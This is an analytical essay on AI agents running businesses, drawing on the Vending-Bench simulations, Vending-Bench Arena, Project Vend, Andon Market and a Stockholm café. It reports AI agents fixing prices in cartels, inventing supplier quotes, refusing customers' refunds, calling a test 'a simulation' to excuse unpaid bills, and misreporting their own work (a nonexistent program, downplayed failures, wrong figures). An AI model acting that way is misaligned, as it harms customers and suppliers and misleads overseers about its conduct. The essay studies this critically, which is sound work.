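The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has twelve slots. It can send and read email, search the web, and check its storage room and bank balance. It can't touch the machine, so it gives instructions to a second AI agent, which plays a human helper and can stock the slots, collect cash and set prices. The first agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens (about 20,000 words) of its history, but it can keep notes.

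To buy stock, the agent finds a wholesaler online and writes to it. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's reply, using real information about what the firm sells. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price *r*, a normal number of daily sales *B*, and a price elasticity *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At a price of *p*, the basic number of sales is roughly:

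*Q* = *B* × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *r*)/*r*)

Suppose a cola normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% above normal, sales fall by 30%, to seven cans. The simulation then adjusts that figure for the weather, the month, the day of the week and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

An agent that can't pay its fee for ten days in a row is bankrupt, and the run ends. Otherwise the run stops after 2,000 messages, however many simulated days have passed. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

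### The 2025 results and the one human player

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. These are some of their results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline is one person who played once, for five hours, without having seen the task before. That is too little to establish how well people do. The person's run covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 120. Sonnet still gained more per day, about $14 compared with about $5 for the person.

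Much of Sonnet's wealth was unsold stock. In its most valuable run, it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash.

### How a late delivery ended a business

Sonnet's five runs varied widely. It sold nothing in the worst run, but in the best it tracked each product's sales and found that weekends were busier, a pattern the human player never noticed.

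Most failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait or check the storage room again, but it usually tried to solve a problem that didn't exist and rarely went back to selling.

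In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime and wrote to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect. Models sometimes recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave up on its business, but then rechecked the date on an email, realised that the goods had arrived, and made some sales.

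Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the two dates were barely correlated (0.17). GPT-4o mini did worse when given a longer memory.

These agents didn't have to deal with banks or landlords, so deployment friction can't explain the failures. The scaffold may explain part of them, since a rule to check storage before restocking would probably have prevented many. But an employer would expect a human worker to learn to do this after the first late delivery, without being given a rule.

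### Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025 Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which drew on the company's experience with real vending machines. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or advertise one thing and deliver another, and even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

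Each run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end. Unsold stock no longer counts, so the new scores aren't comparable with the net worth figures in the 2025 paper.

Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools steadily throughout the year and buy at good prices. The breakdowns typical of early 2025 are therefore no longer the best models' main problem, and models now differ more in how they trade. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, was too trusting. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, and in another case bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

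The record almost tripled in ten months:

| Record as of | Model | Average final balance | Multiple of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 11 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |

The July record is little evidence of progress, because Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the uncertainty of about $2,100 either way that Andon Labs gives for its average. Astra's lead of more than $4,000 is much more convincing. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than its predecessor made.

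### Which test Opus 5's $11,182 came from

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Press reports have mixed up the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to a year of "competitive vending machine operation", which suggests Opus 5 made the money by outcompeting other agents.

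Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, which is separate from the Arena results. In the Arena round of 24 July, it finished second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished behind Opus 5 with about $3,200.

Opus 5 fixed prices with its competitors in the Arena, but price-fixing can't have contributed to the $11,182 record, because the single-player test has no competitors. Other misconduct could have contributed, because the test still has suppliers to deceive and customers to ignore.

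### The $63,000 estimate

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year. It concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". However, the $63,000 is a calculation, and no skilled human has played the simulated year and earned that amount.

The estimate comes to about $173 a day. A player who spent the first two months finding good products and suppliers would have to make about $207 a day for the remaining ten months. Red Bull, the top product in Sonnet's best run in 2025, sold six or seven cans a day. If all twelve slots in the machine sold seven items a day, the player would need a profit of about $2.50 on each of the 84 items to cover the fee and reach $207.

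That is a lot for a soft drink. In one Arena game, the agents discussed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottles that cost them $1.50, a profit of 65 cents each. An agent without rivals can charge more, and Andon Labs stresses that negotiating well lowers costs a lot. Even so, reaching $63,000 in a year would require expensive products, very cheap stock or far more sales per slot than Sonnet managed.

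Astra's $15,515 is about a quarter of the estimate. This suggests room for improvement, but it doesn't mean Astra is a quarter as good as a person. The only person tested so far, on the easier version, did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the successive records and finds a rise of $822 a month. At that rate, the record would reach $63,000 in a little under five years. I wouldn't rely on this projection, because a line through record scores can only go up, and Astra alone raised the record by more than five months' worth of growth at that rate.

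### Why an elevenfold return is not a pass

Suleyman's test asks an agent to multiply its money by ten. By that standard alone, simulated agents passed in November 2025.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Suleyman's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $500 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Final balance | $5,478 | $15,515 | $1,000,000 |
| Multiple | 11 | 31 | 10 |
| Gain | $4,978 | $15,015 | $900,000 |
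| Gain per day, over a year | $14 | $41 | $2,466 |

Gemini gained about $14 a day, roughly what a small vending machine might earn from ten or fifteen drinks. Suleyman wants a gain of $900,000 within a few months, which is 181 times Gemini's total for the simulated year.

A high multiple is easier to reach with a tiny stake. An agent with $500 can spend it on stock, sell that within a week or two, and buy more with the proceeds. Its money grows quickly at first because the machine could sell more than the agent can afford to buy. Once every slot is full of things people want, more cash is of little use. If Astra had started with $100,000 and the same machine, it might have sold no more than it did with $500 and finished with about $115,000, a return of 15%. Even the $63,000 strategy would have left it with less than $165,000.

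A small experiment by Backlund and Petersson fits this explanation. They started GPT-4o mini with $100, $500 or $2,500. It sold far more items with $500 than with $100, but only slightly more with $2,500 than with $500. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the results varied a lot between runs and GPT-4o mini was a weak model that might have wasted any amount of money.

The rules prevent agents from growing in the obvious way, by opening more machines. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 planned a second machine although its job was to run one. At Astra's level of profit, a $900,000 gain would take 60 machines, all in good locations, and people to restock them. Two machines on the same street would also share customers. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation, examines how agents' performance changes with the size of the business. Vending-Bench can't test this because each agent has a single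 machine.

The $500 also leaves out most of the capital, because the simulated company supplies the machine, and a real one might cost $4,000. If the machine counted as part of the agent's starting capital, Gemini would have turned $4,500 into $9,478, or about double, before subtracting any wear on the machine.

Andon Labs pays for the computing, so the agent's profits don't reflect that cost. It calculates that a year of Vending-Bench 2 with Astra costs $810 at list prices, which is more than the agent's starting balance. That is about $2.20 a day, slightly more than the machine's fee, and Astra's profits would easily have covered it. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, made $14,428 using $104 of computing, so subtracting computing costs would cut Astra's lead over it from about $1,090 to about $380.

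The vending simulation also leaves out the first half of Suleyman's test. The agent doesn't invent a product or find a factory, and it gets customers without advertising. Doing well over a simulated year is good evidence that a model can stay organised and buy sensibly, but only weak evidence that it could build a company.

### Cartels, false quotes and ignored refunds

Agents in the Arena can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AIs, but not which models. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

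Claude models had been fixing prices for months. In February, Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised bottled water to $3 and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Inc. Russia counts 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke.

Misconduct towards suppliers and customers occurs even without competitors. Agents told suppliers about cheaper offers that didn't exist. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it used to pay these lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. Several models also ignored customers who were owed refunds or refused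 to pay them.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents with the worst conduct make the most money, but the results don't show that.

| Model | Conduct reported by Andon Labs | Single-player balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds | $9,235 |
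| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined some cartels, no deception found | Much lower than earlier Opus models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier | Lower than Opus 4.7 |

Opus 4.8 most suggests a trade-off between good conduct and profit, because it behaved better than Opus 4.7 and made much less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the low score mostly to poor business sense. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, which would have limited a dishonest agent's earnings too. It also paid about twice as much for stock, and honesty may have contributed to this, since a bluff can lower a price.

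Too much reasoning may have been part of the problem. Opus 4.8 did better on a lower reasoning setting, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled its memory, so it had to summarise its history more often and lost details each time.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model that started cartels in its Arena games, and that it finished last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

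### Instructions that count only money

The agents' instructions encourage some of this. Andon Labs tells each agent that its primary goal is to maximise profits and that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance. Futurism's headline describes this as maximising profits "at all costs". An agent that pays a fair refund loses money and gets no credit for being fair. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the rules let it message its competitors and didn't forbid agreeing on prices.

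The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra had the same goal and didn't lie. Andon Labs could test how much the wording matters by running the same models with an added instruction to obey the law and measuring how their conduct and profits changed.

The agents also often identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered passing it off as market stabilisation. It also argued that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. An agent that treats the test as a game may act differently in a real business, which is a good reason to be careful about predicting real behaviour from the results. Petersson replied in Inc. Russia that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models do.

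### Whether the profit would be legal

Suleyman's 2026 wording requires the agent to make its money "legally". In the United States, where the simulated machines are, competitors who agree to fix prices commit a crime. An agent that fixed prices with competitors in a real market, as Opus 5 did in the Arena, should therefore fail, even if it reached $1 million. Subtracting the cartel's profits and counting the rest would be too generous, partly because nobody could say exactly what the agent would have earned without the cartel.

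The other cases are harder. Inventing a rival quote may be fraud or only aggressive bargaining, depending on local law and what the supplier loses by believing it. Refusing a refund is unlawful if the customer was entitled to one, but a shop that wrongly refuses two refunds in a year is still a lawful business. The organisers of a profit test would have to decide in advance which violations end the attempt and which only require the agent to repay the money.

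Auditors would also need to check more than the accounts. A bank statement can show that an agent has $1 million, but not whether the money came from a cartel. Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading the agents' emails, notes and reasoning, so auditors would need the same records from anyone who claimed to have passed.

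## Can an AI run a real business?

AI agents have run small shops with real stock and customers since early 2025, mostly for Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation. The most successful was a chain of vending machines in Anthropic's offices, which had few loss-making weeks by the end of 2025 but needed a lot of human help. A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both opened in April 2026, were still losing money that autumn.

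### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

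People did the physical work, and Andon charged the shop for it by the hour. The agent's emails went only to Andon's staff, who also played the wholesaler without telling it. The customers and their money were real, but the supply side was closer to a simulation.

The shop lost money. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's falling value but didn't state the size of the loss in the text. The steepest fall came from metal cubes, which Claudius bought in large numbers and sold for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

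Most of the other errors were just as basic. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Claudius also gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. With that discount, an item that costs $3 and is listed at $4 earns nothing. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. A written exam on pricing probably wouldn't have revealed this failure, because Claudius could explain the mistake even though it kept making it.

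Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and clearer instructions would fix many of the failures. It also suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to agree to customers' requests.

### New models and an AI chief executive

The second phase tested that diagnosis. According to the December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

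Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic largely credits a simple rule requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the offers were realistic. A second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered branded merchandise, much of which made a decent profit.

A third agent, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it managed, so it tended to miss the same things.

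Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better models. Staff, who were the customers, also got tired of pestering Claudius for deals. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit partly because Andon bought a laser engraver.

The agents still needed people to keep them within the law. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, and Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People stopped both plans, and the trial suggests that the agents wouldn't have stayed within the law by themselves.

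People also controlled the spending. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay suppliers, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. A person who can refuse any purchase has a lot of influence over the profit.

### The newsroom and the seven machines

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both the first and second set-ups. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the journalists talked it into a kind of socialist revolution, in which it gave away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

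Reporters trying to make a shop fail are much harder on it than ordinary customers. Their success is good evidence that the agent could be manipulated, but weak evidence about whether it could buy and sell sensibly when nobody was trying to fool it. An agent selling to the public online would have to deal with both kinds of customer.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Together, the machines had over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 each, before subtracting the cost of stock, labour or computing. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly.

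Adding these sales to Project Vend's would probably count some of them twice, because one of the agents in the report signs its emails "Vendings and Stuff", the name of the business in Anthropic's offices.

One agent ran a "happy hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1, so a customer paid $1,000 and received $50,000 in credit. By the agent's own count, the happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fulfil and had brought in $40. After somebody asked whether this was financially viable, the agent asked Andon for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Without that help the business would have been bankrupt, so the results of these trials are better than the agents' own decisions would have produced.

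The report also shows why an agent's own account of its work isn't good evidence. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts and described how it worked, down to the names of its inputs, but no such program existed.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon gave $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test, to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. They put the money in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit.

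Luna chose the stock, designed the logo, and found painters online and instructed them by phone. It also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The store had three employees, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Felix Johnson earned $24 an hour and the two others $22, with no health benefits.

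The shop opened on 10 April. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had failed to schedule any staff for the opening. Backlund told ABC7 News in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that another scheduling mistake later that month closed the shop for three days, and that Luna then wrote a series of messages playing down the problem.

The store's stock was odd. The best-known problem is in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The *New York Times* reporter also found four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, and shirts whose smiley-face logo had printed as a plain circle. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. A mug cost $28 and a bar of soap $10.

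Luna made some sensible choices. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna mentions consignment deals with local artists. Under these deals, the shop pays artists only after their work sells, so it can fill its walls without tying up cash. In Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, one artist said she had negotiated the terms directly with Luna.

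The founders made at least one important retail decision themselves: they left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices by telephone. This improved the experiment but probably lost some sales, since many people would rather put an item back than phone an AI to ask its price.

### Who pays the rent

The rent is $7,500 a month, which comes to $90,000 a year and $270,000 over three years. One year's rent would use up nine-tenths of Luna's money before it had paid any wages or bought any stock.

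One employee working eight hours a day, seven days a week, at $22 an hour costs about $5,350 a month. With the rent, the shop would spend almost $12,900 a month before buying any candles. Without any sales, the $100,000 would run out in less than eight months.

But Luna may not be paying the rent. Johnson told Axios that the companies behind the shop would cover rent and operations for three years so the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. Axios calls Andon an arm of Anthropic, though most accounts describe it as a separate start-up. If Johnson is right, Luna has a subsidy worth up to $270,000 in rent alone, which would have to be taken into account when judging any profit it reported.

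Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to the Ukrainian summary. That seems too low to cover the full costs. Rent is roughly $250 a day and one employee costs $176, which leaves $74 to buy goods that sell for $500. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would have to sell about $850 a day to break even, or about $350 if rent is excluded. Luna may have left out part of the rent or assumed very cheap stock.

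### Whether the shop made a profit

In ABC7 New York's version of the same television report, Backlund said of Luna that "now she is making a profit". The *New York Times* reported the same month that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening.

Backlund may have meant that Luna was selling things for more than they cost. If the shop buys a mug for $8 and sells it for $28, it makes $20, which a shopkeeper might well call a profit. But it would have to sell 12 or 13 mugs a day to pay the rent. This is a guess, and he may have misspoken, but the remark can't be true of the business as a whole.

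It also isn't entirely clear what the $13,000 measures. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives about the same figure as the amount Luna had spent. If that is correct, the shop's loss was smaller, as long as its unsold candles were worth something. The figure probably includes some stock or setup costs, because the shop had been open for only two weeks and $13,000 is about what rent and one employee would cost for a whole month.

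Later reports agree that the shop was losing money. Shortly after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In August, four months after the opening, Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop had made sales but no profit. In mid-September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* still described losses, but also said the staff were content.

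Few new shops make money in their first five months, and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager for comparison, so the losses don't show that Luna did worse than a person would have. Luna's errors are better evidence, because a competent manager wouldn't sell the toilet seat covers or forget to staff the opening.

### Who fired the employee

Stan's report described Luna's first dismissal of a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People did much of what headlines described as an AI firing a human. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

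Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's unreliable memory, a problem Suleyman had worried about, caused the delay. Andon had to remind Luna that the policy existed.

Andon is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon work out what the worker is owed. This is humane, but it means Luna has never had to manage a payroll it couldn't afford.

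Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon. The publicity has value that won't appear in the shop's accounts, and it brings in customers who wouldn't otherwise cross town to buy a candle. Luna acknowledged in its post that "the novelty brings people in once", and that quality would have to bring them back. But if Andon wanted only good publicity, it probably wouldn't have told reporters about the losses and the forgotten policy.

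### The café in Stockholm

Andon opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Many people would expect a software agent to fail at tedious work like dealing with utilities and permits.

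The ordering was much worse. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. According to Andon, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), when the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

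By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Andon hoped that most of the spending was on setup, a reasonable hope after less than a month. Sales averaged about $200 a day, which was a modest start.

By November the café was doing worse. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. At $8 each, ten purchases would bring in $80, which wouldn't pay one barista for a day. On many days, running the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in. The best agents in the vending simulation, by contrast, could easily have paid for their own computing.

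Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) explains part of the decline. During the summer, Mona stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food because unsold pastries were going in the bin. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Waste fell, but people who came for lunch walked out, and some told the barista they would never come back. By November, Andon had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty.

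A café manager who sees people leaving hungry every lunchtime would normally order sandwiches. The staff knew about the problem, and Mona could message them on Slack at any time. Some customers would have stopped coming once the novelty wore off, whatever the café served.

### The live trials against Suleyman's conditions

The table compares the trials with the profit test. A dash means that the accounts described above don't give the information.

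| Trial | Starting money | Time | Result | Legality | Human decisions | Human acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 | A few months | $1 million | Must be legal | May approve "various points" | May open accounts and sign documents |
| Project Vend, phase one | – | About a month | Loss | No breach reported | Choosing the site | Supplying and restocking |
| Project Vend, phase two | – | Several months | Few losing weeks by the end | Staff stopped an illegal contract | Checking purchases, rescuing bad deals | Delivering and restocking |
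| Newsroom | – | – | Gave away stock | – | – | – |
| Seven office machines | – | To August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit | – | Regular guidance, review of some emails | Ordering, restocking, refunds |
| Andon Market | $100,000 and a lease | Five months to September 2026 | Still losing money | Andon obtained permits and employs the staff | Site, lease, no price tags, final say on the dismissal | Payroll and all work in the shop |
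| Stockholm café | $21,000 | Seven months to November 2026 | Still no profit | Agent obtained a seating permit | Changing the model | Preparing and serving everything |

Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". That is a fair description of daily trading, but it leaves out some of the largest decisions. Somebody had to sign the lease for Luna, which Suleyman's rules would allow, but choosing the shop was a business decision that fixed the biggest cost and the kind of customer who would walk past. A human entrepreneur with $100,000 might have sold the candles online instead of spending $90,000 a year on rent.

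Relying on humans for physical work is easier to accept, since human shop owners also pay people to stack shelves, and Suleyman's agent would pay a factory. The agent should still bear the cost, as Claudius did when it paid Andon by the hour. But the employees also supply some judgement for free, such as knowing what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven.

The founders told KTVU that they would give Luna better models as companies released them. That is sensible for a business with a three-year lease, but a profit in 2028 would then come from the work of a series of models, and people would have chosen when to replace each one.

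None of these shops was set up to multiply its money by ten, and Suleyman had online retail in mind. Bottleneck Labs' one-day app trial was closer to that setting but far too short. For Luna to gain $900,000 in six months, Andon Market would have to make a profit of about $4,900 a day. Even if the mugs, rent and staff cost nothing, it would have to sell 175 of its $28 mugs every day.

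## Does a profit show ability, luck or market conditions?

One profitable result can't separate ability from luck or market conditions, though enough attempts could. If Luna had turned its $100,000 at Andon Market into $1 million, most people would have concluded that it was good at business, even though it might only have been lucky or been the first shop to reach customers who would have bought from anyone.

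### How often luck alone would pass

Imagine an agent with no skill that makes only fair bets, on which it neither gains nor loses money on average. It starts with $100,000 and keeps betting until it has $1 million or nothing. Because every bet is fair, the average balance of many such agents stays at $100,000, however they choose their bets. If *p* is the chance of reaching $1 million, then:

*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $100,000

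So *p* is one in ten. The agent's chance is the same whether it stakes everything on a single bet at nine to one or makes thousands of small bets. A time limit can only lower the chance, because some agents will run out of time before reaching the target or losing everything. Fees also lower it, while a rising market raises it slightly.

If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, about ten of every 100 such agents would pass. That is a high false-positive rate for a test meant to detect an important new ability. Requiring three passes in a row, each starting from a fresh $100,000, would cut an agent's chance of passing by luck to one in a thousand, provided the attempts are independent.

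### The failures nobody reports

The one-in-ten chance applies to an attempt that the organisers announce in advance. If a company runs several attempts in private and publishes only the best, the chance that at least one succeeds rises quickly with the number of attempts.

| Attempts by agents with no skill | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 100 | over 99.99% |

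Suppose a skilled agent would pass half the time, five times as often as an agent with no skill. A pass in one announced attempt is then fairly good evidence of skill. With 20 secret attempts, the skilled agent is almost certain to pass at least once, but the unskilled one has an 88% chance of doing so, and the published success is almost worthless as evidence. About one unskilled agent in 1,000 will pass three times, so even the three-pass rule fails if enough agents enter, unless the organisers name the agent being tested in advance.

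Profitable AI models are easy to find in trading contests. The Flat Circle blog tracked 11 such contests, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2026). At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts running on the same Qwen model traded their owners' real money in a market of 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. The median account finished with 49% of its starting money, but 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Someone who wanted to advertise the model could have chosen from more than 560 success stories. But the model can't be the reason some accounts made a profit and others didn't, because they all used it. Part of the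 difference came from the settings the owners chose. Owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions made a profit much more often.

Successes can also go unreported. In the same Bloomberg report, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, predicted that when AI trading strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because secrecy will be more profitable than publicity. Public results could therefore understate what the best agents can do, although an unreported success can't be counted as a pass.

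### Why the retail setting limits luck

An agent with no skill would lose much of its money in retail. It would order a product that few people want and still owe the factory, the shipping company and the platform. If unskilled sellers finished with $40,000 on average, at most 4% of them could have $1 million, because that 4% alone would bring the average to $40,000.

Profit from many small sales also depends less on luck than profit from one large bet. An agent that makes $20 on each folding dog bowl has to sell 45,000 of them to gain $900,000, and it can't find that many buyers by accident. Some luck remains in the choice of product. If a celebrity posted a picture of a dog eating from the bowl, for example, the agent would sell out even if it had planned its advertising badly.

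The January 2026 wording allows any legal way of making money, which makes it possible again to pass by luck. An agent could buy risky options or trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money and have close to a one-in-ten chance of passing without understanding either market. This version even favours reckless agents, because a gambler would sometimes pass, while an agent that could reliably turn $100,000 into $300,000 would fail every time despite being extremely valuable.

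### Alpha Arena

The best-known attempt to rank AI models by trading profit is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1. It ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and other numerical data, but no news, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. All six had the same instructions, and no human intervened.

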